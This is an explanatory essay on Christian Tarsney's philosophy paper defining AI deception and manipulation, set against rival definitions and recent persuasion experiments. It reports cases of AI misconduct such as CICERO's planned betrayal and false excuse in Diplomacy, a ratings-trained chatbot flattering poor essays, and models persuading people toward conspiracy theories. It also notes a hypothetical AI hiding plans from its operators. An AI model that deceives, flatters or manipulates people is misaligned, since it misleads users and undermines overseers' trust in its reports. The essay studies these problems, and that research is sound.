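# Christian Tarsney on when AI-generated statements deceive or manipulate

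## Why does Tarsney want a separate standard of deception for AI?

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), by Christian Tarsney, is a philosophy paper about when AI-generated statements deceive or manipulate their readers. It focuses on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to produce language in reply to a prompt. Tarsney argues that AI systems should meet stricter standards than people do, and he defines deception and manipulation accordingly. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move its reader away from the beliefs she would endorse after seeing the available information and having time to think. It is manipulative if it tends to move her away from the choices she would endorse under the same conditions. Neither definition depends on what the system wanted or believed, or on whether the statement is literally true.

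According to his University of Toronto staff profile, *Christian Tarsney*, Tarsney works mostly on ethics and decision-making under uncertainty and turned to AI only recently. He posted the preprint in January 2024, while at the University of Texas at Austin. Tarsney's curriculum vitae (2025) lists a June 2024 talk on the paper at University College London and a move to Toronto in August 2025. The published version, Tarsney (2025), *Deception and manipulation in generative AI*, appeared in a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* (volume 182, number 7). Its abstract follows the preprint's almost word for word but omits the closing claim that AI systems without goals of their own can help guard against more powerful ones that have them. The arguments below are from the preprint.

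### The traditional definition

Philosophers have usually defined deception in terms of the deceiver's intentions and beliefs. James Edwin Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives the traditional definition: to deceive someone is to intentionally cause her to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, a failed attempt is not deception. A true statement can deceive, as in the entry's example of Bill Clinton saying "There is no improper relationship" in the present tense so that people would conclude there had never been one.

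Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm, Thomas Feehan and Jonathan Adler, hold that a person can deceive without intending to. In one of Mahon's cases, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes away expecting C. S. Lewis. On this view Steffi has deceived Paul, while philosophers who require intention would say only that she misled him. Thomas Carson does not require the deceiver to believe that what he conveys is false. If Michael has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, Carson counts this as deception. That might help with a machine that has no beliefs, but Carson still requires the deceiver to act intentionally.

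The idea that deception can occur without intent is not new, as Tarsney acknowledges in a footnote. He adds an argument that AI gives us special reasons to adopt it.

### Whose intention?

His first reason is that the traditional definition is very hard to apply to AI. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions at all. Even if they agreed, someone would still have to work out which belief or intention lay behind a particular sentence. We can more or less do this with other people because we have an innate ability to infer what others think, introspection, and thousands of years of shared experience. Tarsney points out that we lack these advantages with AI.

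Relying on the intention of the human who uses the AI often solves the problem. If a scammer has an LLM write phishing emails, prosecutors can treat the emails as the scammer's own. But Tarsney describes two cases in which no human has the required intention. In one, an LLM hallucinates, mistakenly producing a falsehood that slanders a real person. In the other, a political campaign uses an LLM to write and send individual text messages, some of them misleading in ways that nobody on the staff knew about or intended. Voters who receive them may end up with the same false beliefs as if a staff member had lied to them.

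*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) had already identified the gap in the law. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive. When the speaker is an AI, those laws would apply only to people who did not choose the words and could often plausibly deny having asked for a lie. Evans and colleagues note that negligence might fill part of the gap. A campaign that sends thousands of messages without anyone reading them first is arguably careless, whatever its organizers intended.

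This first reason may be getting weaker. Tarsney himself thought that agreed methods for finding out what an LLM "really believes" might be only a few years off, and there has been progress. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments). For every case they asked for 16 judgments or decisions, and checked whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. The predictions put those answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

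This weakens the half of the argument that concerns beliefs, at least for anyone who thinks that to have a belief is to behave predictably as if one had it. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons, which raises a new difficulty because a belief may then belong to one conversation and not to the model as a whole. The study does not address intentions, which Tarsney expected to be the harder problem. Opinion remains split on whether LLMs have them, and a legal standard that depended on the answer could not be applied until the question was settled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that LLMs have the kinds of agency people attribute to them, while *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a modest case for attributing minds to them, provided we don't assume that their mental states are just like ours.

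### Mild deception at scale

The second reason would hold even if we could read a machine's mind. People tolerate a good deal of misleading speech from each other. A lawyer can tell the jury "I am confident that you will find my client innocent" without feeling confident, and we don't consider it fraud. A carmaker can advertise its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks the damage stays manageable because we expect such statements and discount them, and because people are roughly equal in intelligence and persuasive skill, which limits what anyone can achieve by choosing truths selectively. A swindler, for example, generally has to tell outright lies to take someone's life savings.

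AI could remove both limits. An LLM can write to millions of people at once, tailor each message, and produce vast numbers of product reviews, news articles and opinion pieces. Rival persuaders won't necessarily cancel each other out, since one party might gain an edge in an election just by getting a new model a few months before the other. Future systems may also persuade better than any human and find ways to mislead people without breaking our ordinary rules. People's trust in AI could also make them easier to steer. Tarsney writes that he follows navigation apps so blindly that one could easily direct him past particular billboards or restaurants. The app could do this without telling him anything false, and a driver who didn't suspect a detour would have no reason to question the route.

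The evidence on persuasion has grown since Tarsney wrote. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that seven leading LLMs outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so it may matter which model a campaign can get. A larger study suggests that access to a particular model may matter less. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes the study's experiments, on 19 models with over 76,000 participants, in *How do AI models persuade?* The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports from the same research that very small, widely available models can be tuned to persuade as well as huge proprietary ones.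 That makes a lasting monopoly on persuasion less likely, but it also means that more people would need to be policed.

The most persuasive AI arguments in that research tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). This finding is awkward for Tarsney because, if it holds, a plain rule against false statements would already catch a good part of the problem, and AI that misleads skillfully using only true statements is still mostly a prediction. Persuasion also differs from deception, since a message that changes a voter's mind may bring her closer to the view she would reach after a week of reading.

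Stricter rules also need to be enforceable. Tarsney borrows the case for this from Evans and colleagues, who give several reasons why high standards might cost less for AI than for people:

- AI systems may eventually avoid falsehoods more consistently than even trained humans, such as scientists and lawyers speaking in court.
- Developers might build systems that cannot lie even when someone instructs them to.
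- Evaluators could record everything a system says and check it automatically, which would be intolerable surveillance if done to people.
- A machine's freedom to lie seems less worth protecting than a person's.

These reasons apply only partly to Tarsney's standard. Evans and colleagues were defending a rule about truth, which they chose partly because a checker can look at what the system said without tracing the effects. Tarsney's standard depends on how a statement affects people's beliefs and choices, which is much harder to find out.

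At least one AI company has accepted a stricter standard for its own models. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, rules out even white lies, such as claiming to like a present. Its reasons, which overlap with Tarsney's, are that people will need to be able to trust increasingly capable systems, and that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. But these honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts. A persuasive essay written at a user's request does not count as lying and falls under Anthropic's separate rules on avoiding harm. The campaign messages Tarsney discusses would presumably fall under those rules too, though on his account they may still deceive the voters who get them.

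### Three requirements for a definition

To address these problems, a definition of deception must cover statements that are true but misleading. Tarsney imagines a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" while knowing that everyone will, and a news channel that reports crime after crime by members of one group without claiming that the group is unusually criminal. The traditional definition covers both cases, but a rule against false statements does not, so Tarsney objects to requiring only truthfulness. Evans and colleagues suggest that users of a truthful system could protect themselves by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day's independent research would change their minds. Tarsney likes the idea but doubts that it is enough. People who receive an advertisement usually cannot ask it questions, some users will not think to ask, and others might trust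 a capable system so much that they see no need.

Tarsney also thinks the definition must work without mental states. This is partly because people dispute whether machines have minds, but he puts more weight on the fact that our practical concern is the effect on people. A system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He grants that intentions could still be useful evidence, because a system that aims to deceive may do so in a wider range of situations, and that they may matter for blame. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view and calls the case for worrying about deception "intrinsically intentional". But that paper is about strategic deception and scheming, and a misleading campaign text can do harm even if the system that wrote it wasn't scheming.

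The last requirement is that the definition use what people would themselves endorse as its standard, rather than what is true or good for them. This is the most contentious of the three and rests on an argument about paternalism.

### The argument against paternalism

Tarsney objects that a seemingly simpler, objective standard would permit, and perhaps even require, speech that we would ordinarily call deceptive or manipulative. Under that standard, speech is deceptive if it leads someone to believe something false or contrary to the evidence, and manipulative if it leads her to act in ways that harm her or are morally worse. Some people who hear about a vaccine's side effects will overreact and decide that vaccines in general are unsafe. A system designed to make people believe what the evidence supports could prevent this by hiding the side effects. Likewise, a system designed to make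 people act well could exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise to someone who does not care enough about the long-term ones.

Tarsney takes no position on paternalism in general, but he claims that we should not approve of AI systems practising it on humans "for now or in the foreseeable future". Distinguishing benevolent steering from malign steering would require judgments about which beliefs are rational and what is good for people, and those judgments are controversial. Where they are not, he adds, paternalism is generally unnecessary. In practice, developers and regulators would make these judgments, so allowing AI paternalism would amount to building systems that promote their beliefs and values. He therefore compares a statement's effect with what the addressee would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which have to be modest enough that researchers could put real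 people in them, or close to them, and see what they think.

The remark that uncontroversial paternalism is unnecessary seems the easiest step to dispute. Almost everyone agrees that exercise is good for you, yet many of them don't do any. An AI that exaggerated a little to get them to exercise would not be imposing a contested value on them. Evans and colleagues list the loss of beneficial falsehoods among the drawbacks of their own truthfulness standard, and a ban on AI paternalism has the same drawback.

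A critic could also say that the vaccine example proves less than it appears to, because the verdict depends on which belief is assessed. Someone who never hears about the side effects may have a more accurate belief about whether vaccines are generally safe, but a less accurate one about what this vaccine might do to her. Concealing the side effects counts as deceptive about the second belief under an objective standard too. It may not count as deceptive about the first even under Tarsney's standard, if she would agree on reflection that vaccines are safe. Similarly, exaggerating the short-term benefits of exercise deceives her about those benefits, but it does not manipulate her choice to exercise if she would endorse that choice.

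The two standards differ more clearly on questions where informed people disagree. Suppose an AI-written message persuades a voter to support a tax cut. Under an objective standard, somebody has to settle whether supporting the cut is harmful before anyone can say whether the message manipulated her. Tarsney's standard only requires knowing what she would have thought of her choice if she'd had the information and time to consider it.

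## When does an AI statement deceive or manipulate on his account?

Tarsney defines deception relative to a question and manipulation relative to a choice. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move its addressee's opinion on the question "further away from the beliefs that she would endorse" in semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative if it tends to move her behavior in the choice further from the behavior she would endorse under those conditions. The addressee is the person the statement reaches, and a statement can be any length, from a text message to a long report. The wording quoted here is from the preprint, and Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, quotes the same definition of deception from the 2025 journal article.

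Because of the words "tends to", a statement can be deceptive even if a particular reader sees through it, whereas the traditional definition excludes failed attempts.

### Semi-ideal conditions

Someone is in semi-ideal conditions if others have presented her with all the available information that bears on the question or choice, and she has had enough time to think, given how difficult it is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. Philosophers often imagine a much more perfect reasoner. Tarsney's falls short of that ideal in four ways:

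- She has only the public information, which may leave out important facts.
- She has seen the records but need not know what they show. They might prove that a drug is dangerous without her drawing that conclusion.
- She may reason badly.
- Her time and other resources are limited.

Nobody could test a more idealized standard, because nobody can observe what a perfectly rational voter would believe. Anyone who applied it would have to guess, and might well guess something close to their own opinion.

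Even semi-ideal conditions are demanding, though. The public record on whether minimum wages reduce employment includes hundreds of studies. Somebody has to decide which are relevant, what order to present them in, and how much time the reader needs. People who disagree about minimum wages might also disagree about these choices, which could bring back some of the controversial judgments that Tarsney wanted to avoid.

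### Advice from a better-informed self

In Tarsney's usage, to endorse a belief or choice is to judge from semi-ideal conditions that it is rational or otherwise appropriate for oneself in one's actual circumstances. What a person would endorse is usually, but not always, what she would believe or do if she were in semi-ideal conditions herself. Suppose a woman choosing a pension wonders whether to spend the weekend reading about fees. A version of her who had already seen all the information would surely tell her to do the reading, but wouldn't do it herself. If the standard were what the informed version would do, an AI that suggested the reading would be manipulative, because it would be moving her away from that standard.

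Tarsney says in a footnote that an earlier draft of his paper used the standard that fails here. It came from "ideal exemplar" theories in metaethics, which hold that a person ought to do what an idealized version of her would do in her place. He now follows "ideal advisor" theories, which hold that she ought to do what the idealized version would want her actual self to do. He credits the classic argument for the change to a 1995 paper by the philosopher Michael Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) illustrates the argument with a case that Smith borrowed from Gary Watson. A squash player who has just lost is so angry that he might smash his opponent in the face if he went over to shake hands. A fully rational version of him would not be angry and could safely go over, but would want his actual self to stay where he was.

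The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this leaves a puzzle about why the more rational self would have any desires about the actual one. Tarsney can largely avoid this puzzle, because researchers could ask a real person who has read the material what she should have done before reading it. She would have to set aside what she had just learned, which may be difficult.

For beliefs, Tarsney presumably means the advisor standard to use the probability that a person's informed self would assign, rather than the one that was rational given what the person knew. Suppose a voter knows nothing about a candidate and thinks it as likely as not that he took bribes, while public records show that he did. Her informed self might say that 50 percent was a rational estimate for someone who knew so little. If that were the belief she endorsed, telling the voter the truth would be deceptive, because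 it would move her away from 50 percent. When Tarsney explains distance, he uses the probability that she would assign under semi-ideal conditions, and the phrase "or otherwise appropriate" allows her informed self to recommend that probability.

### A worked example

Tarsney explains distance for a yes-or-no question using letters for the probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a new road would reduce traffic, and would give it 0.7 under semi-ideal conditions. A message that raises her probability to 0.6 is not deceptive, because it brings her closer to 0.7. A message that lowers it to 0.4 is deceptive, because it leaves her 0.3 away instead of 0.2. A message that raises it to 0.95 is also deceptive, because it leaves her 0.25 too high. An AI can therefore deceive people by overselling a claim that they ought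 to believe more strongly than they do.

Distance can also be measured without subtraction. Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a credence p in this example is 0.7 × ln(0.7/p) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/(1 − p)). In a long series of similar claims, 70 percent of them true, the reader would receive a penalty for each claim based on the probability she gave to what actually happened. The penalty is small if that probability was high and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The divergence is the average extra penalty per claim for using p instead of 0.7.

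| Credence after the message | Difference from 0.7 | Divergence from the semi-ideal credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0.20 | 0.082 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.184 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.022 |
| 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.115 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.324 |

The two measures give different results at 0.88. By subtraction, the reader is slightly closer to 0.7 than when she started, so the message was not deceptive. By divergence, she is further away, because she now gives only 0.12 to a possibility that warrants 0.3, and this measure penalizes overconfidence heavily. Overselling becomes deceptive above 0.90 on the first measure and above about 0.86 on the second. Swapping the two sets of probabilities in the divergence formula moves its limit to about 0.88. Tarsney mentions divergence only as an example and doesn't specify a direction, so anyone enforcing the standard against exaggeration would have to choose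 a measure and, if it is divergence, a direction.

### The car advertisement

There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two choices, so Tarsney simply ranks them. He compares the option the addressee would have chosen if the speaker had not intervened with the option the statement tends to make her choose. The statement is manipulative if, under semi-ideal conditions, she would regard the second option as worse for her actual self.

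In one of Tarsney's examples, a carmaker advertises its safety award and omits a rival's award from a more credible organization. Suppose the advertisement persuades a buyer to choose the carmaker's car when she would otherwise have chosen the rival's. If she would consider the rival's car the better buy after reading about both awards and everything else relevant, the advertisement manipulated her. It probably also deceived her, by making her too confident that the carmaker's car was safer.

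If the advertised car is much cheaper, however, she might still prefer it after learning about the other award. In that case the advertisement deceived her about safety but did not manipulate her purchase. The advertisement was also not manipulative if, without it, she would have bought a third car that she would consider worse than either. It then improved her choice, even though the rival's car would have been better still.

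A statement can also manipulate without deceiving. A shopping app might remind a customer at midnight that her basket is still full, which she already knew. If she then buys shoes that she would, on reflection, consider a waste of money, the reminder changed her choice without changing any relevant belief.

The vaccine example that Tarsney used against paternalism raises a harder problem for his own account. Suppose an AI accurately describes a rare side effect, and a reader who would otherwise have had the vaccine panics and refuses it. Her belief about the side effect is now more accurate, but she has made a choice that she would not endorse. If readers tend to react like this, the honest description is manipulative on his account. Hiding the side effect would be deceptive, so the AI would need to disclose it without causing panic, perhaps by comparing it with the risks of the disease,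 but this may not always be possible.

### Hard cases

Thormann objects that honest mistakes can count as deceptive under this definition. True statements can too, if the public record is wrong. Suppose every published trial suggests that a drug is safe. A patient has a credence of 0.2 that it is dangerous, and would lower this to 0.1 if she read all the trials. But the manufacturer has unpublished data showing that the drug damages the liver, and an AI with access to it warns her, which raises her credence to 0.9. The warning is true and well supported, but it counts as deceptive because it moves her away from the belief she would endorse, while a message repeating the published reassurances would not.

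Tarsney could reply that if the AI publishes the data with its warning, the data become available information and her semi-ideal credence rises too. But his definition does not specify whether to count the information available before the statement or after it, and some information should stay private, such as a confidential scan that a hospital's AI might tell a patient shows a tumor. One solution would be to count any relevant records the speaker has as available information. This would require no claim about the speaker's mind, but it would make the standard harder for outsiders to apply.

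An online critic of a different broad definition of deception raises another difficulty. Almost any AI output will leave someone with a less accurate belief about something, so if that is enough for deception, almost every output is deceptive, whereas no output is deceptive if the AI has to mislead people about everything. The critic gives the example of a teacher who uses a basic but flawed model as a step towards deeper understanding. A manipulative teacher could cause the same changes in belief, so the critic concludes that the difference must lie in the teacher's motive.

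Tarsney avoids part of this problem by defining deception relative to a question. If an AI tutor tells a child that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, the statement may be deceptive about how electrons move but not about what atoms contain, so the whole lesson need not count as deceptive. The child's informed self might even endorse the planetary picture as appropriate for an eleven-year-old, in which case the tutor's motive wouldn't matter.

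But someone still has to choose the questions. A regulator could look only at what the user asked, but most advertisements and campaign messages don't answer anyone's question. The regulator could instead look at questions that affect important decisions, but would then have to judge which decisions are important. Without a rule for choosing questions, almost any text could count as deceptive or not, depending on whether a critic or the company that produced it picks the question.

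A bias that survives reflection is harder for Tarsney's account to handle, because semi-ideal conditions do not guarantee good reasoning. A man might go on believing that immigrants commit most of the crime in his town even after studying statistics that show otherwise. An accurate article that made him doubt this for an afternoon would then be deceptive for him, while a news channel that strengthened his belief might not be. Tarsney could accept this result to avoid letting developers decide whose beliefs are irrational. How serious the problem is depends on how many people would keep such beliefs after seeing the evidence and having time to think.

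Addressees can also react differently to the same words. Suppose the message about the road reaches 1,000 people who all start at 0.5 and would all endorse 0.7. It moves 900 of them to 0.6 and the other 100 to 0.95. Their average distance from 0.7 falls from 0.20 to 0.115, so the message does not tend to mislead the group, but it misleads the 100 people whose distance rises to 0.25. Tarsney's definition refers to a single addressee, which suits a personalized message. For a mass mailing, the group average is much easier to measure, but a campaign could then mislead a few swing voters and still pass the test by informing everyone else.

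### Measuring the effect

The most direct test Tarsney describes compares people's beliefs or choices at baseline, after they have seen the AI's output, and in conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can manage. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with many people and a wide range of questions. To assess the risk of misuse, they could use prompts that encourage the AI to deceive, or that ask it to persuade but don't discourage deception. Evaluators could then publish trustworthiness scores, developers could train models to do better, and regulators could ban the worst models.

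Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made the first two measurements with over 76,000 participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the preprint of the study that the AI Security Institute described. The researchers asked UK adults how far they agreed with statements about a political issue, had an AI try to persuade them in a conversation that typically lasted nine minutes, and asked again. They compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across the conditions they tested was 9.4 percentage points, and they estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would have an effect of 15.9 points.

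They did not measure what participants would have thought after seeing the evidence on both sides and having time to consider it. Someone who moved nine points towards a policy may have moved closer to her considered view or further from it. Hackenburg and colleagues did check the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made, but accuracy doesn't settle this question, since a selection of true claims can mislead people and a false claim can move them in a direction they would endorse. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, but that doesn't help much either, because people can hold on to a view that they would give up if they looked into it.

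Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer, because they measured beliefs three times. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Among participants whose AI argued for the theory, belief started at about 55 on a 100-point scale and rose by 13.6 points. The researchers then told them that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

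If the final rating were the participants' considered view, the first conversation would have been deceptive on average, since it moved them from about 6 points away from that view to about 19. But a one-sided rebuttal is a poor substitute for semi-ideal conditions. Participants did not see all the public evidence, and being told that they had been fooled may have made them overcorrect. The experiment also included only people who had rated their belief between 25 and 75, so it provides little evidence about how firmly held biases would respond to reflection.

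Another experiment supports Tarsney's decision to look beyond literal falsehood. When Costello and colleagues instructed the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction. A fact-checking model rated only 5.9 percent of its claims as false. The estimated gap between the effects of arguing for a theory and arguing against it also varied widely, from 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants to 39.1 in the most persuadable, so an average could hide a large effect on some people.

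Tarsney thinks the full test is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He estimates that testing a single model would take thousands of hours of human work. That seems about right, since 50 people spending two hours on each of 100 questions would work 10,000 hours in total. There are few cutting-edge base models, but developers can cheaply train variants of them for particular purposes, and he expects advertisers and campaigns to use their own. A variant could often mislead people even if its base model rarely does. He therefore proposes automating at least part of the work.

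Tarsney may be too pessimistic about how much work the measurements would take. The third takes the most time, but it doesn't depend on the model. Researchers could find out once what informed people think about a set of questions and use the answers to test every model, until new evidence appeared. Each model would then need only an ordinary persuasion experiment, like those that Hackenburg and colleagues ran on 19 models. This would give averages for groups of similar people rather than a result for each person, and it would not help with a campaign's private model that researchers can't test.

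## Is it right to leave out falsehood, goals and intentions?

Most other definitions of AI deception keep at least one condition that Tarsney drops. They may require that the addressee ends up with a false belief, that the AI gains something from that belief, or that the AI meant to cause it. Researchers add such conditions largely to separate deception from honest mistakes, a distinction his definition does not make.

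### False beliefs that serve another outcome

The closest rival definition is in *AI Deception*, a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) that the journal *Patterns* published in 2024. They say an AI system deceives when it systematically causes others to form false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human writing.

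One of their main examples is CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta tried to make it honest, for instance by training it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. But Park and colleagues found a planned betrayal in the game transcripts. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO had made the plan with Germany first, so this was not a change of plan. On another occasion, after a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

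Park and colleagues do not require literal beliefs or goals, although "promoting an outcome" sounds like something that only a creature with goals can do. They ask whether the system regularly behaves in ways we would call deceptive in a person, and whether its training or design explains that behavior. In an appendix, they add that the system may have goals anyway, appealing to functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or desire because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. On one version, wanting to win is just being disposed to act in ways that would lead to winning if one's beliefs were true. CICERO's remark about its girlfriend makes sense as an attempt to gain a player's trust, and some functionalists would treat the usefulness of that explanation as evidence that CICERO really had the goal. Others would also want to find suitable representations inside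 the system.

Tarsney thinks the definition still arguably attributes intentions, although he notes that Park and colleagues say we need not take this literally. The objection seems weak, because we can read the outcome clause as a claim about causes. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and it praises bad essays more often as training goes on. The company could train a second copy without the ratings and see whether the flattery disappears, without having to decide whether the chatbot wants anything. An outsider could not run this test, though. A regulator looking at a campaign's misleading text message may not know what the campaign trained its model to do.

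The clause is also vague about which falsehoods count as deception. Park and colleagues exclude falsehoods that an AI produces by accident, but they include imitation, such as a model repeating the myth that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. A model that invents a plausible citation is also continuing a text in the way its training rewarded, so it is hard to see why only repeating the myth promotes an outcome.

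Tarsney's other objection to requiring falsehood is that a third party has to judge whether the addressee's belief is false. This is easy for CICERO's promise but hard for a claim that a tax cut will pay for itself, where a developer or regulator would be imposing its own opinion. Requiring falsehood does have an advantage, because Tarsney's definition can class the AI's truthful warning to a patient about unpublished drug data as deceptive, while Park and colleagues' definition cannot.

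Park and colleagues handle overselling less well. If the new road in the earlier example does reduce traffic, a message that makes the reader far too confident of this gives her no false belief about the road. To call the message deceptive, they would have to identify some other false belief, perhaps about how strong the evidence was.

### Intention, benefit and secrecy

In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) keep intention in the definition of deception and try to make it measurable. They define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. They define belief and intention by how an agent would act in different circumstances. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knows the claim is true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. It intends an effect if it would have chosen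 differently had the effect already been guaranteed.

Their main example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the army knows which. It gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. Its opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. In the equilibrium they examine, the army always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the army retreats.

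A weak army therefore gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating and being attacked. If the opponent were never going to attack, the army would retreat and get 3. So it defends in order to prevent the attack, which makes the effect intentional. The opponent acts as though the army is strong and would attack if it knew the army was weak, so it has a false belief. The army would defend whether it was weak or strong, so by their test it does not believe that it is strong, and all the conditions for deception are met.

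Tarsney objects that this method attributes mental states to AI and again needs someone to judge what is false. Ward and colleagues can reply that by "beliefs" and "intentions" they mean only patterns of behavior. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), which uses their definitions, also points this out. But Ward and colleagues admit that behavior may not reveal what an agent believes or intends. The method also needs a list of possible moves and payoffs, which nobody has for a chatbot talking to a customer.

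In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) define deception by its benefit to the AI rather than by intention, adapting a definition from research on animal signals. An AI deceives a person if its signal or silence conveys something false, and she responds in a way that benefits the AI and would be appropriate if what it conveyed were true. This definition includes white lies. The benefit can be a better score on the AI's training objective, or progress towards a goal that researchers infer from its behavior in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney considers the training objective too narrow and thinks that inferred goals bring back the problem of attributing preferences to AI. He also objects that a third party must judge both what is false and which response is appropriate. However, Kenton and colleagues have a practical reason for requiring a benefit. Developers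 can stop rewarding deception, whereas errors have many causes, including chance.

Kenton and colleagues treat a person's response to an AI as manipulated if it benefits the AI and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. Tarsney replies that bypassing deliberation can be harmless, as when someone follows a trustworthy AI's advice without thinking about it. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may cover jokes and stories with plot twists, but they would rather identify too many cases than too few.

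Pressure is a harder case for Tarsney. Suppose a companion chatbot threatens to stop talking to a lonely user unless he goes to the gym, and he would agree on reflection that he should go. He makes the choice he would endorse and forms no false beliefs, so on Tarsney's account the threat neither manipulated nor deceived him, though many people would call it manipulation.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organizes definitions of manipulation around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The definition Tarsney criticizes covers systems that act as if they were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone. He thinks "as if" doesn't help much, because a system could push people in a consistent direction without its behavior as a whole fitting any coherent set of incentives. He also considers covertness unnecessary, since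 an advertisement can manipulate people who know it is an advertisement.

Carroll and colleagues could answer that covertness concerns *how* an AI is trying to influence someone. A voter may know that a message is a campaign advertisement without knowing that an AI chose its wording to exploit her fear of losing her home. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still includes it in the definition.

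Tarsney considers the truthfulness standard proposed by Evans and colleagues too narrow. They focus on "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have known this. Tarsney doubts that people will ask the right follow-up questions, and he worries that a capable system could answer them misleadingly without clearly lying. Evans and colleagues could reply that someone other than the addressee can ask the questions. For example, a regulator could ask a campaign's model whether an impartial auditor would call its last message misleading. That would work only if the regulator had access to the model and the model answered truthfully.

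### Four cases

The table applies five of these tests to the same cases. Evans and colleagues do not define deception, so their entries show whether each statement is a negligent falsehood.

| Case | Tarsney | Park and colleagues | Ward and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM invents a court ruling and readers believe it | Yes | Not if it is an accident | No | Only if the AI benefits | Yes, if it could have known |
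| An advertisement mentions a car's safety award but not a rival's better one | Yes, if buyers become too confident | Yes, if the AI is optimizing for sales | Only if the AI intends the effect | Yes, if sales raise its reward | No |
| CICERO promises to defend England after plotting with Germany | Depends on what information is "available" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot trained on user ratings praises a poor essay | Yes, if the writer becomes too confident | Yes | Only if the AI intends the effect | Yes | Yes, if it could have known the praise was false |

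Surprisingly, CICERO's lie to England might not count as deceptive on Tarsney's account. Semi-ideal conditions include only publicly available information, so they leave out CICERO's private messages to Germany. England's player might still have decided, after studying the game, that allies often lie, in which case the promise made England too trusting. But if CICERO had kept its word in a hundred earlier games, the player might have decided to trust it. The lie would then not count as deceptive, because it would have moved England closer to the belief that England would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

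Counting the speaker's own records as available information would fix this, and would also help with the drug warning. The fix matters outside board games too. An AI that hides its plans from its operators is in the same position as CICERO, because the best evidence against its reassurances may be in records that only it has seen.

### Mary, John and the seahorse

Thormann, a doctoral student at Ruhr University Bochum, raises the problem of error in an unfinished paper. Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday and tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He laughs at her, and because she hates it when he belittles her, she shows him the phone. He comes to believe that it is Tuesday. Mary's statement meets Tarsney's definition of deception, even though she believed it, because she has moved John away from what he would believe if he had the correct date.

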